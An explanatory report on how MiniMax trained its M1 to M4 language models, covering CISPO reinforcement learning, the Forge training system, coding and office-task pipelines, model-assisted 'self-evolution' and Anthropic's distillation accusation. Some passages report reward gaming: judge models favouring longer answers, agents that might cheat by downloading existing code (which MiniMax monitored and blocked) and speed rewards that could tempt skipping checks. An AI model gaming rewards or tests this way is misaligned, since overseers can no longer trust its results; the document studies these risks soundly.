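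The announcement names two Chinese products, Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 SuperNode from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. A supernode links many chips closely enough to work as one large machine. M4 needs such a system because its weights alone, at 8 bits per parameter, would fill 19 chips with as much memory as the 950DT. 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) reported that MiniMax had deployed and optimised M4 for inference on both products, and 财新网 also described the work on Chinese chips as inference.

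Reinforcement learning also involves inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning and evaluation account for 30–40% of its total research and development computing, and that the throughput advantage makes large-scale reinforcement learning affordable. Huawei's chips may therefore have generated some of the attempts that M4 learned from. But in its announcement, MiniMax does not identify the chips it used for pre-training or give each platform's share of the work, so there is no basis for describing M4 as trained on Chinese chips.

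## Reinforcement learning from M1 to M4

MiniMax introduced its reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO, with M1 in June 2025 and still used it for M4. The scale of training changed far more than the method. M1's training ran on 512 chips for three weeks, while the software used to train M4 handles clusters of 10,000 chips.

### How policy-gradient training works

CISPO is a policy-gradient method. "Policy" is the term for the model, because it selects each next token. Once several of the model's answers to the same question have been scored, the training software calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its score, or reward, is above or below the group's average. The software then makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative.

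For M1, MiniMax took the formula for the advantage from GRPO, a method developed by DeepSeek:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four answers were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

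Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing to the result. Over many answers, helpful tokens appear more often in good answers, so the unwarranted adjustments to other tokens tend to cancel out.

Generating answers is slow, so the software uses each batch for several updates, 16 in M1's case. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. The software corrects for this with a ratio called the importance weight:

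r = current probability of the token ÷ its probability when the model wrote it

### Why rare tokens stopped counting

The ratio can become very large, and large ratios make training unstable. PPO, a widely used method that OpenAI published in 2017, deals with this by clipping. For each token, it maximises

min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â)

The clip function keeps the ratio between two limits, for example 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2. When a token has a positive advantage and its ratio exceeds 1.2, the expression stays at 1.2·Â however much the token's probability rises, so the token no longer influences the update.

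GRPO clips in the same way, and MiniMax found that this clipping kept the model from developing long chains of reasoning. The company traced the problem to words such as "However", "Wait", "Recheck" and "Aha", which often mark the point where the model rechecks its work and tries another approach. The base model rarely used these words, so their ratios rose quickly, and clipping excluded them from every update after the first.

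This problem hardly affects common tokens. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.024, but one that starts at 0.90 can never reach that ratio because its probability cannot exceed 1.

### How CISPO keeps them

CISPO limits the importance weight but leaves the token in the calculation. It maximises

J = (1 ÷ Σᵢ|oᵢ|) · Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢ,ₜ) · Âᵢ,ₜ · ln π(oᵢ,ₜ), with r̂ᵢ,ₜ = min(rᵢ,ₜ, 1 + ε)

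Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and π(oᵢ,ₜ) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer's token *t*. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that the software treats the weight as a fixed number, so training can increase J only by changing the token probabilities. Each token affects the update with strength r̂ × Â, which the cap limits but never reduces to zero.

The table follows "Wait" through both methods after one update, with a common token for comparison. The cap of 1.2 is only an illustration.

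| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Advantage | Strength with PPO | Strength with CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" in the right answer | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 1.73 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| "Wait" in the right answer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0 | 2.1 |
| "Wait" in a wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | −0.58 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

After the probability of "Wait" has risen by one percentage point, PPO stops encouraging the word in the right answer but continues to discourage it at full strength in a wrong answer. CISPO continues to train on the word in both answers.

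MiniMax acknowledges that the cap makes the updates slightly biased. Unlike PPO, CISPO also keeps increasing a token's probability after it has already risen a lot. MiniMax set no lower limit on the weight and adjusted only the upper limit.

To compare the methods, MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the AIME 2024 competition. CISPO clearly outperformed GRPO at the same number of training steps. It also matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit for clipping, in half as many steps. This is good evidence that CISPO speeds up learning on that task, but it comes from one model and one competition of 30 problems. The gain for M1 may have been different, because Qwen2.5-32B is a conventional model with full attention and MiniMax had found the clipping problem especially severe in its own hybrid design.

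### M1's training run

Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained MiniMax-01's text model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning material. It then trained the model on examples of long, reflective reasoning, so that the model could already reason this way when reinforcement learning began.

The reinforcement learning tasks consisted of nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles of 41 kinds, 30,000 programming problems, several thousand software repairs and 25,000 general tasks. For mathematics, MiniMax had a strong reasoning model attempt each problem ten times and dropped those it never solved or almost always solved. Training started with tasks that a program could check, and MiniMax gradually added tasks that needed another model as a judge.

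The judges tended to prefer longer answers, whether or not the reasoning was better. MiniMax could not remove this bias beforehand, so it watched for answers that grew longer without getting better and recalibrated the judges whenever that happened.

The full run took three weeks on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 chip-hours at $2.07 each. The figure covers only reinforcement learning and excludes the additional pre-training, failed experiments and staff. The additional pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. That is two-thirds as many as the original pre-training of MiniMax-01.

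The mismatch between M1's generation and training software was so damaging because it distorted the importance weight. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.020 and the training software gives it 0.025, the weight is 1.25 even before training has changed the model. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities was roughly 0.9. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers raised it to about 0.99, where it stayed throughout training.

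M1 also needed unusual settings for AdamW, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. A gradient indicates how a parameter should change to improve the result. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The usual constant is 10⁻⁸, but most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. With that constant, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would have produced a step a millionth of the normal size. MiniMax lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵, which raises that step to about 91% of normal.

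### From 40,000 to 80,000 tokens of reasoning

MiniMax raised M1's output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in steps of 8,000. The company moved to the next step once the model's predictions had stabilised and its longest answers were approaching the limit. For this phase, it removed easy tasks and reduced the share of synthetic reasoning data, because that data had led to repetitive answers.

Late in each stage, the ends of long answers began to turn into garbled text. Wrong answers were growing longer much faster than right ones, so the last part of the window contained mostly wrong answers, and training there mainly penalized what the model wrote. MiniMax changed how it weighted long and short answers and lowered CISPO's cap. It also stopped any answer in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

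The larger budget helped most with mathematics and logic. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the score barely changed, from 55.6 to 56.0. On a test of retail customer service, it fell from 67.8 to 63.5. The larger budget therefore did little for the practical tasks MiniMax turned to next.

### Forge

An agent's attempt at a task is harder to train on than a maths answer. In the M2 series, one attempt could contain thousands of actions and up to 192,000 tokens, and take anywhere from seconds to hours. MiniMax built a system called Forge to handle such attempts. The company's post *Forge*, which accompanied M2.5 in February 2026, describes three conflicting goals: processing many tokens per second, keeping training stable, and allowing any kind of agent.

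#### Separating the agent from the training

Forge runs agents and their tools separately from the software that generates tokens and the software that updates the model. A gateway passes each agent's requests to the model, and a shared store collects the results for training. Developers can therefore add an agent without changing the training software, and they can scale each part independently.

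This matters because the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds, the programs that give it tools and instructions, and MiniMax found large gaps in its own tests. It connected hundreds of types of scaffold to Forge, with thousands of tool-calling formats. It also counts more than 100,000 "scaffolds and environments" for M2.5, most of which must be environments.

With a white-box agent, Forge has access to and control over how the scaffold manages the model's context, for example when it deletes old search results to make room. MiniMax had found that a model performs worse if it first encounters such deletions in use, so Forge includes them in training. With a black-box agent, Forge receives only the requests to the model and its replies, which is enough for training because each request and its reply form one training example. Companies with their own agent software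 can thus get a model trained with similar programs, even if MiniMax doesn't know how those programs work internally. MiniMax reports consistent gains with black-box agents.

#### Attempts of unequal length

If the trainer takes attempts strictly in the order they started, one slow task can leave the whole cluster idle. If it takes whichever attempt finishes first, the early batches contain mostly short, easy tasks and the later batches contain mostly hard ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* links that imbalance to unstable training.

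Forge uses a compromise called windowed FIFO, after "first in, first out". The trainer can take any finished attempt, but only from a window at the front of the queue. In MiniMax's example, the window is 30% of the queue, so with ten attempts queued, the trainer could choose among the first three. If the second and third finished early, it could use them at once, but the other seven would have to wait for the first, even if they were already done. MiniMax says that this greatly reduces idle time, but gives no figure.

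#### Shared beginnings

Each step of an agent's session repeats the text of all earlier steps. If every step is a separate training example, the trainer processes the same beginning repeatedly. Forge merges these examples into a tree, so it processes their shared beginning once and branches only where the texts differ. The updates are mathematically the same as without merging.

MiniMax reports that this made training up to 40 times as fast. Such a large factor is possible when sessions are long. Suppose a session has 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. As separate examples, the steps contain 2.55 million tokens in total, because each example repeats all the earlier tokens. The merged tree contains only 100,000, or 25.5 times fewer. With 79 steps the factor would be 40, and with shorter sessions it would be smaller.

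The 40-fold gain also applies only to updating the model, not to generating the attempts. If the two stages ran in sequence and each took half the total time, a 40-fold gain in one would make the whole process slightly less than twice as fast.

#### Faster generation

Forge speeds up generation with speculative decoding. It trains the draft modules alongside the main model, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the main model and the predictions of fixed draft modules would become less and less accurate. Forge also runs prefill and decode separately so that they do not slow each other down. All the servers share a cache, so the model does not have to reprocess a conversation's history at each step.

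### One mixed run for M2

MiniMax adapted CISPO for the M2 series by calculating a separate advantage for each step of an agent's session, based on the rewards that follow that step. An early action can therefore get credit for a later success, but no action gets credit for what happened before it.

MiniMax trained on reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general conversation together. Training only on agent tasks risked making the model forget other skills, and training on one field after another let gains in one field erode gains in another. Over several stages, MiniMax increased the difficulty, the length of the texts and the share of coding and agent tasks. For M4, it also wanted to combine skills from many fields in one model, but first trained them separately.

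### Scaling up for M4

MiniMax designed Forge V2.0 for models of about 3 trillion parameters, a context window of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 accelerators. Such a cluster has about 20 times as many chips as M1's run used, although the chips differ.

At this scale, failures are routine. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day. According to MiniMax, M4's training also used on the order of a million sandboxes, any of which could crash partway through a long task. The company built fault tolerance into the training software, the clusters and the sandboxes, so a single failure no longer interrupts training.

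M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much computation as its pre-training, compared with about 7% for M1. The M1 figure is a rough estimate that assumes the chips ran at 40% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. At that speed, M1's pre-training, including the original training of MiniMax-01, would have taken about 3.6 million chip-hours to perform about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. MiniMax reportedly plans to raise reinforcement learning's share to 50%.

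MiniMax uses 30–40% of its research and development computing for reinforcement learning and evaluation. This share is higher than the 20% figure for M4 partly because it includes evaluation. It is also a share of all research computing, while the 20% compares reinforcement learning with M4's pre-training. If pre-training took 100 units of computation, reinforcement learning would take 20, or about 17% of the two combined. Evaluation and experimental runs could account for much of the gap between 17% and 30–40%.

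### Reinforcement learning with 4-bit numbers

MiniMax reduced the cost of M4's reinforcement learning by using 4-bit numbers, according to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了* (2026), an article on M4's technical report. This creates a new version of M1's mismatch. The training software stores the parameters precisely, but the copy that generates the attempts has only 16 possible codes for each number, so rounding can erase a small update.

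In a common 4-bit format, for instance, the next value after 1 is 1.5. If training raises a parameter from 1 to 1.01, ordinary rounding returns it to 1 in the 4-bit copy. Stochastic rounding, one of MiniMax's two remedies, would round it up to 1.5 in 2% of cases and down to 1 in the rest. The average is 1.01, so across many parameters the copy reflects the change. The other remedy is to start reinforcement learning from high-precision weights saved during the previous training stage.

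For M4, MiniMax updates the main matrices with a newer algorithm, Muon, and uses AdamW only for parts such as the output layer and the table that converts tokens into vectors. It also adjusted AdamW's constant again, this time because very weak gradients, which had too little effect with M1, had been adding up over long training and making the parameters drift.

### Twenty-eight specialists

MiniMax trained a model on examples of good answers, made 28 copies of it, and turned each copy into a specialist with separate reinforcement learning. 雷峰网 reported that these specialists cover more than seven broad fields. Each has its own tasks, environments and reward rules, so training one cannot disturb another. MiniMax can also add a specialist without retraining the others.

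凤凰网 reported that MiniMax trained the specialists in parallel on several clusters. This arrangement suits a company with several kinds of chip, because separate runs do not have to exchange updates constantly, as the parts of a single large run would. But MiniMax has to store 28 models, each about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, or 38 terabytes in all.

### Merging the specialists

MiniMax combined the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a teacher model writes answers and a student model learns to imitate them. The student then sees only situations that the teacher got into, and it may not know how to recover from a mistake the teacher would never have made. In on-policy distillation, the student does the work and the teacher assesses it:

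1. The student attempts a task and writes every token itself.
2. The specialist for that field reads the same text and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens.
3. The training software compares the two probabilities for each token. It makes tokens that the specialist favours more likely and the others less likely.

Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanation of the method published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as MiniMax did for MSA's index branch, but in its reverse form:

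D = average of ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

The average covers tokens that the student wrote, and training reduces D. Suppose the student chose a command to which it gave a probability of 0.40, while the specialist gave it 0.10. The logarithm is 1.39, and training makes the command less likely. If the student gave another command 0.20 and the specialist gave it 0.60, the logarithm is −1.10, and training makes that command more likely.

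This gives the student much more information than a reward at the end of a task. A session of 1,000 steps may fail because of a single bad step. An end-of-task reward lowers the probability of every step in that session, while the specialist can identify the bad one.

The method also saves computation because the specialists don't have to run the tasks again or send the student a probability for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary the size of M2's, they would have to send 200,064 numbers per token instead of one.

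Long sessions still take a lot of chip time, since the student has to generate them. MiniMax first trained the student only on the beginnings of sessions, then lengthened these excerpts once it had learned them. 雷峰网 reported that the student came close to the specialists or slightly surpassed them on the tests DeepSWE, ProgramBench and AutomationBench. This approach took about 40% of the chip time that training on complete sessions would have taken.

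MiniMax also reduced Muon's momentum, which determines how strongly earlier updates influence the next one, from 0.95 to 0.80. The average gap between the student's and the specialists' log probabilities then narrowed from about 0.060 to 0.048. A gap of 0.048 means that the specialists give the student's tokens a geometric average of about 95% of the probability that the student gives them. Even a small gap can matter in an agent's session, where one wrong command may decide the outcome. The three tests are therefore better evidence that the merging worked, though they cover only part of what the 28 specialists learned.

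## Training the models to work as agents

M1's reinforcement learning tasks came mostly from mathematics, logic and programming. Agent work became the main aim with M2, which MiniMax introduced as "a Mini model built for Max coding & agentic workflows". *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how the company produced training data for coding and for what it calls "cowork", which covers web research, office documents, financial analysis and slides. MiniMax considers trustworthy scoring essential to this training, because a model learns the wrong behaviour when its work is scored incorrectly.

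### A coding task, from pull request to reward

GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, supplied the raw material for software repair tasks. A pull request on GitHub is a proposed change to a program, with a description and often some tests. Suppose a library for reading dates rejects 29 February 2000. Its author knew that years divisible by 100 are not leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400. A volunteer submits a pull request with a correction and a new test. M2's pipeline would turn it into a training task in five steps:

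1. Software collects the pull request and the bug report linked to it. It keeps only requests from public projects with permissive licences that the project accepted and that include relevant tests.
2. An agent writes a script that installs the library and everything it depends on in a closed-off container. It runs the script, reads the error messages and corrects the script until the library works. This is harder in languages such as Java, Go, Rust and C++ than in Python, because compilers, build tools and dependencies all have to match.
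3. The pipeline labels the request as a bug fix, since new features and speed improvements need different scoring.
4. It picks out two sets of tests. The test for 29 February 2000 fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. A test that the library rejects 29 February 1900 passes on both versions and is a pass-to-pass test. The volunteer's own correction has to pass both sets, or the task is invalid.
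5. A model compares the description with the tests. If the bug report mentions only "some dates" but a test expects a particular error message, the model adds the missing detail.

During training, M2 receives the description and the old code, works on the problem in a sandbox, and is rewarded if its code passes both sets of tests. The pass-to-pass tests catch careless fixes. If M2 made the library accept 29 February in every year, the new test would pass, but the test for 1900 would fail.

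For a new feature, the reward depends on the tests that came with it. For a speed improvement, the tests must pass before and after the change, and their running time must differ by a stable, significant amount.

MiniMax also makes several tasks from one pull request by planting extra bugs or merging neighbouring changes into a multi-step repair. It can also reverse the task, so the agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. In the example, the agent would have to think to test 29 February 2000. The pipeline covers more than ten programming languages.

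A reward of this kind misses any error that the tests don't catch. For example, a repair that made an exception only for the year 2000 would pass both tests above, but the library would still reject 29 February 2400. An agent may also find an existing solution instead of writing one. When MiniMax later tested M3 on building software from a written description, it monitored the agent's commands and blocked those it judged to be cheating, such as downloading existing code.

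Pull requests contain few command-line jobs, such as configuring a server, so MiniMax built tasks of this kind from questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. An agent turned each suitable question into a container and a test script, and repaired them until the test passed. MiniMax then removed hints such as file paths from the instructions and preferred the versions that a reference model seldom solved.

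### When tests are not enough

An application built from scratch has no existing tests, and its quality is partly a matter of taste. To create training tasks of this kind, engineers wrote templates that specified technologies and realistic uses, and a language model expanded them into many different requests. The engineers also wrote guidance on good practice, partly to correct habits of MiniMax's earlier models, such as overusing gradient backgrounds. The model was given all of this guidance while it produced example applications, but MiniMax deleted parts of it before training on the examples, so the model learned to follow the advice even when it wasn't provided.

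A second agent scores the result by using the application. It first checks that the program installs and starts, and rejects it immediately if it doesn't. It then opens the application in an automated browser, presses buttons, fills in forms and tries to complete the main functions. Finally, it assesses the layout and colours, though this judgement remains one model's preference. The agent marks each criterion yes or no and must provide evidence. Testing the application this way is more reliable than having a model read the code, since a button can look correct in the code and do nothing on the screen.

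The cowork tasks combine exact checks with judge models in different proportions.

| Work | How MiniMax creates the tasks | What decides whether it accepts an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | A model rewrites a question to hide the names in it | The answer must rest on evidence the agent retrieved; a judge scores longer reports |
| Office documents | A model invents tasks and supporting files for many occupations | A judge looks for good and bad behaviour, critical errors, regional fit and depth of reasoning |
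| Financial questions | An agent runs financial tools first, and a model derives questions from the results | Mainly a match with the known values |
| Spreadsheets | An agent performs operations on a workbook, and a model works backwards to a question | Software recalculates the formulas and compares the cells |
| Slides | A model writes requests based on business documents or existing presentations | The file must work; rules check the layout, and a model judges an image of the slides |

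Hiding names in the question makes a search task harder in controlled steps. An agent can answer "When did the architect of the Sydney Opera House die?" with one search. If the question describes the building only as a concert hall with a roof like sails, the agent has to identify it first. The evidence requirement matters because a model may remember the answer from pre-training, and rewarding a remembered answer would teach it to skip the search.

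MiniMax built the financial and spreadsheet tasks backwards from their results, which guarantees that each has a correct answer. Office document tasks have no such guarantee, so MiniMax based them on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and included some of the benchmark's own tasks. It also reports M2.7's score on a version of GDPval. If that version shares any tasks with the training set, the score is weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar office work.

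For all the cowork fields, M2 learned from example sessions produced by other models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls these models "a rotating set of strong teacher models" and does not name them. MiniMax varied the scaffold between sessions so that M2 would not depend on one arrangement of tools.

In reinforcement learning, the reward at each step of a session has three parts:

r = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf

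The last term is the score for the task itself. The process term penalises malformed tool calls and mixing languages, and rewards well-structured reasoning, so the model gets some feedback before the end of a long session. The speed term compares the time the agent took with a reference time. If three searches take 20 seconds each, an agent that runs them in parallel finishes in 20 seconds instead of a minute and gets a higher reward for the same answer. The coefficients α and β keep the process and speed terms in proportion to the task score. If speed had too much weight, for instance, an agent would gain by skipping checks.

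### Why M2's earlier reasoning must stay in the context

M2 reasons before each tool call instead of planning everything at the start. MiniMax calls this interleaved thinking. Each turn *t* consists of some reasoning rₜ, an action aₜ and the tool's output oₜ, and all three go into the history H that the model reads in the next turn:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (rₜ, aₜ) + oₜ

Some scaffolds delete the reasoning after each turn to save space, which leaves only the actions and outputs. Suppose that, in the date example, M2 first suspects a time zone problem, runs a test and rules it out. If the scaffold deletes that conclusion, M2 sees only the command and its output on the next turn. It has to work out again why it ran the test and what the result meant. It may repeat the test or return to the wrong theory, and such losses add up over hundreds of turns.

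MiniMax therefore tells developers to send the model's reasoning back unchanged and warns that M2 performs worse without it. Part of the reason is probably that MiniMax trained M2 on sessions that included the earlier reasoning. MiniMax tested the effect by deleting that reasoning before each call. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that keeping it improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in web research and software engineering, but gives no figures.

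The practice makes the context longer, and MiniMax does not always keep the full history. In some of its web research tests with M2.7, the scaffold deleted all the model's replies and tool outputs whenever the session exceeded 30% of the context window, or roughly 60,000 tokens. On one such test with M3, MiniMax discarded the history at 64,000 tokens, although the model's window holds a million. Clearing the history may help more than keeping it when a search has many dead ends.

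### What changed from M2.1 to M3

M2.1's gains in more programming languages probably depended on the second step of the pull request pipeline, since agents had the most trouble building environments for languages other than Python.

MiniMax gave M2.5 additional training in search and office work. The effect is clearest on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where M2.5 scored 76.3, up from 44 for M2.

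M2.7 improved on M2.5 most in larger pieces of work. On MiniMax's own tests, its score for building a complete code repository from a description rose from 26.6 to 39.8, and its score for financial modelling rose from 33.8 to 57.0. MiniMax attributes the first gain to new training data for building repositories. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, M2.7 fell from 85.2 to 81.8, so the additional agent training may have reduced its general knowledge somewhat.

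MiniMax observes that scores rose most where it had added new types of tasks. M2.7 scored 27.5 points higher than M2 on Toolathlon, a test of working with many different tools, and about 12 points higher on graduate-level science questions. This supports the company's view that the data drove the progress, but M2 had much more room to improve on Toolathlon, where it scored about 19, than on the science questions, where it scored about 78.

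M3's training shifted from tasks with a single instruction toward long collaborations. MiniMax built a simulator of a developer who adds requirements, discusses solutions, objects to results and switches to other tasks. The company also trained M3 together with its agent program, MiniMax Code, in which some agents produce work and others check it. M3 can also operate desktop programs because it can process images of the screen.

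### What MiniMax calls self-evolution

MiniMax uses the term "self-evolution" for a model's work on its own development. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2.7 did this in two ways.

M2.7 helped the reinforcement learning team run training experiments. Researchers planned an experiment and set the goal. M2.7 then followed the run, read the logs, looked for the cause of abnormal measurements, corrected code and adjusted settings. The researchers reviewed the results and made the major decisions, and M2.7 could continue limited analyses between reviews. It worked in a scaffold that an internal version of the model had written without any human code.

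MiniMax estimates that M2.7 took over 30–50% of the team's daily workload. If the model did that share instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the team would work 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The actual speed-up is probably smaller, because the model's work takes time and much of the time in this kind of research goes into waiting for training runs to finish, which automating the analysis does not shorten.

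M2.7 also improved a programming scaffold that MiniMax used internally. In each round, it analysed failed attempts, changed the scaffold's code and measured the effect. It completed 100 rounds without human intervention, and performance on the company's internal evaluations rose by 30%. M2.7 found better combinations of settings and added a mechanism that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop.

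These edits changed the program around the model, not its weights, and people had chosen the goal. If M2.7 selected its changes using the same tasks that were used to measure the final gain, part of the 30% could come from overfitting to those tasks.

MLE Bench Lite, a test with 22 small machine-learning competitions, gives firmer evidence because the final score comes from data that the agent did not use to choose its solution. M2.7 had 24 hours for each run. After every attempt, it recorded what had happened in a memory file and wrote a critique of its work, which it used to plan the next attempt. The share of competitions in which it won a medal rose during the runs and averaged 66.6% across three of them, compared with 51.5% for M2.5 and 75.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In its best run, M2.7 won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze.

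#### M3 as an engineer and a trainer

M3 took on tasks closer to the development of language models. In one demonstration, MiniMax asked it to speed up matrix multiplication on NVIDIA chips. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation when a large model runs. M3 began with a description, a test script and a code skeleton that didn't run. In about 24 hours, it made 1,959 tool calls, submitted 147 versions, and raised the program's speed from 7.6% to 71.3% of the chip's peak.

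M3's best version was its 145th, which came after several long stretches without progress. MiniMax reports that most other models it tried made no progress after their first 30 submissions and stopped, and that Claude Opus 4.7 was the only exception. Persistence helps on a task like this because the speed of every submission is measured exactly.

MiniMax also tested M3 on PostTrainBench, where it had 12 hours to improve four models that had only completed pre-training. M3 had to create training data, choose a method, train the models, and decide what to change after each evaluation. It scored 0.37, compared with 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.39 for GPT-5.5. M3 changed the weights of other models without human help. But the five tests that determined the score were fixed in advance, so M3 did not have to choose what the models should be good at, which is a large part of developing a new model.

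#### The 15% figure for M4

For M4, MiniMax used earlier versions of the model to build training data, refine reinforcement learning, optimise infrastructure and monitor training. ifeng (凤凰网) reported that this work on the model and its successors used about 15% of the computing power for post-training research and development.

The figure shows that MiniMax considers the method useful enough to give it a substantial share of a scarce resource, but it doesn't measure how much better M4 became or how much time the company saved. Many other things changed between M3 and M4. At the partner event on 6 December, Yan said that only one department had worked on language models during M3's development, while the whole company worked on M4. He also said that specialists from different professions now help improve the model itself instead of only preparing data and evaluations. To isolate the models'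 contribution, MiniMax would have to compare similar projects with and without their help.

The examples from M2.7 to M4 show that models can do a good deal of the engineering involved in improving models, particularly when a program can score each attempt. They do not show that each model makes the next one better at this work, so that progress accelerates.

### A browser written in 24 hours

The longest single task in MiniMax's presentation of M4 was building a web browser, which the model worked on for 24 hours, starting from an empty folder. 凤凰网 reported that M4 made more than 4,000 tool calls and produced a graphical desktop browser with about 120,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. M4 wrote components to read HTML, arrange the page according to its style rules, draw graphics and run JavaScript. It repeatedly ran the program, looked for faults and corrected them.

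That is about one tool call every 22 seconds and an average of 30 lines of finished code per call. At roughly ten tokens per line, the code would come to 1.2 million tokens, more than M4's context window can hold. The model must therefore have reread parts of the program as needed. An early mistake in how the components fit together could have spoiled hours of later work, so the run is a good demonstration of sustained effort.

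The number of lines is a poor measure of how well the browser works. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a developer guided a single coding agent to a working browser in three days, with only 20,000 lines of Rust. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. The software company Cursor had just run a large group of agents for almost a week, and they had written more than a million lines for its own browser. Willison, a software developer, noted that when Cursor announced the project, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions, which the company added shortly afterwards.

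Results from the public test collections that browser makers use to check whether pages display correctly would make M4's browser easier to judge. Willison calls such collections "the cheat code" for this kind of project because they give an agent precise feedback at every step. Browsers are also among the best-documented programs, and M4's training data probably included the code of existing ones. An equally large program for a company's private needs would have no such public tests, documentation or existing code to draw on.

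The technology outlet 爱范儿, which had access to M4 before the launch, tried it on several shorter projects (*新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, 2026). One was a 3D stadium for a ticket website, in which buyers could see the view from each seat. One copy of M4 did the work while another advised it and looked for errors. In an hour and a half, they wrote over 7,000 lines of code for a stadium with nearly 50,000 seats. M4 noticed by itself that the rows in front blocked the view from some seats, and fixed the problem. Another Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours with the same instructions.

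In another test, M4 edited photographs in Adobe Lightroom by looking at the screen. It began with one picture at a time, then switched to applying the settings to the whole group, and finished in 16 minutes. A smaller DeepSeek model edited the pictures one by one throughout and took 40 minutes. M4 did less well at modelling human faces. 爱范儿 was enthusiastic about the model and tried each project only once or a few times. Its results are consistent with those from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, on which Artificial Analysis gave M4 56% and M3 2%, according to IT之家.

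### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of secretly collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

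Distillation is an ordinary technique, and MiniMax used a form of it to merge M4's specialists. Anthropic objects to the use of its model without permission. It does not sell access to Claude in China and alleges that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of corporate law, which goes further than Anthropic's own post.

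Answers from a stronger model would be valuable for the kind of training MiniMax was doing. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on tasks it always fails. Training it on another model's successful sessions can get it to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. Anthropic says the requests it traced to MiniMax focused on agentic coding and on using and coordinating tools.

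Anthropic based its attribution on request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. It detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model in question. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that period, nearly half the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. So large a shift across many accounts suggests central control, although an ordinary customer might also try a new model quickly.

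The post summarises this evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the count. Even Anthropic may find it hard to establish the count, because resellers of Claude access can mix such requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with MiniMax and cites the case to support American export controls on chips, which it has long favoured.

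Even if MiniMax did send the requests, that would not prove how it used the answers. Anthropic mentions that MiniMax could have trained a model directly on them or had Claude write tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not name the MiniMax model that was in training, but M2.5 is a plausible candidate because it came out 11 days before the accusation.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* mentions teacher models without naming them, which is consistent with Anthropic's accusation but does not confirm it. These teachers could have been open models or MiniMax's own, and the paper mentions them in connection with cowork, whereas the accusation centres on coding and tools.

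It is also unclear how much Claude's answers could have contributed. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, the 13 million answers would total 13 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of M2's pre-training data. They could matter more than that share suggests, because examples of successful agent work are much rarer than ordinary text and are used later in training. At 50 exchanges per session, they would make up 260,000 sessions, enough to noticeably improve a model's skill as an agent.

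## Benchmark results and what they show

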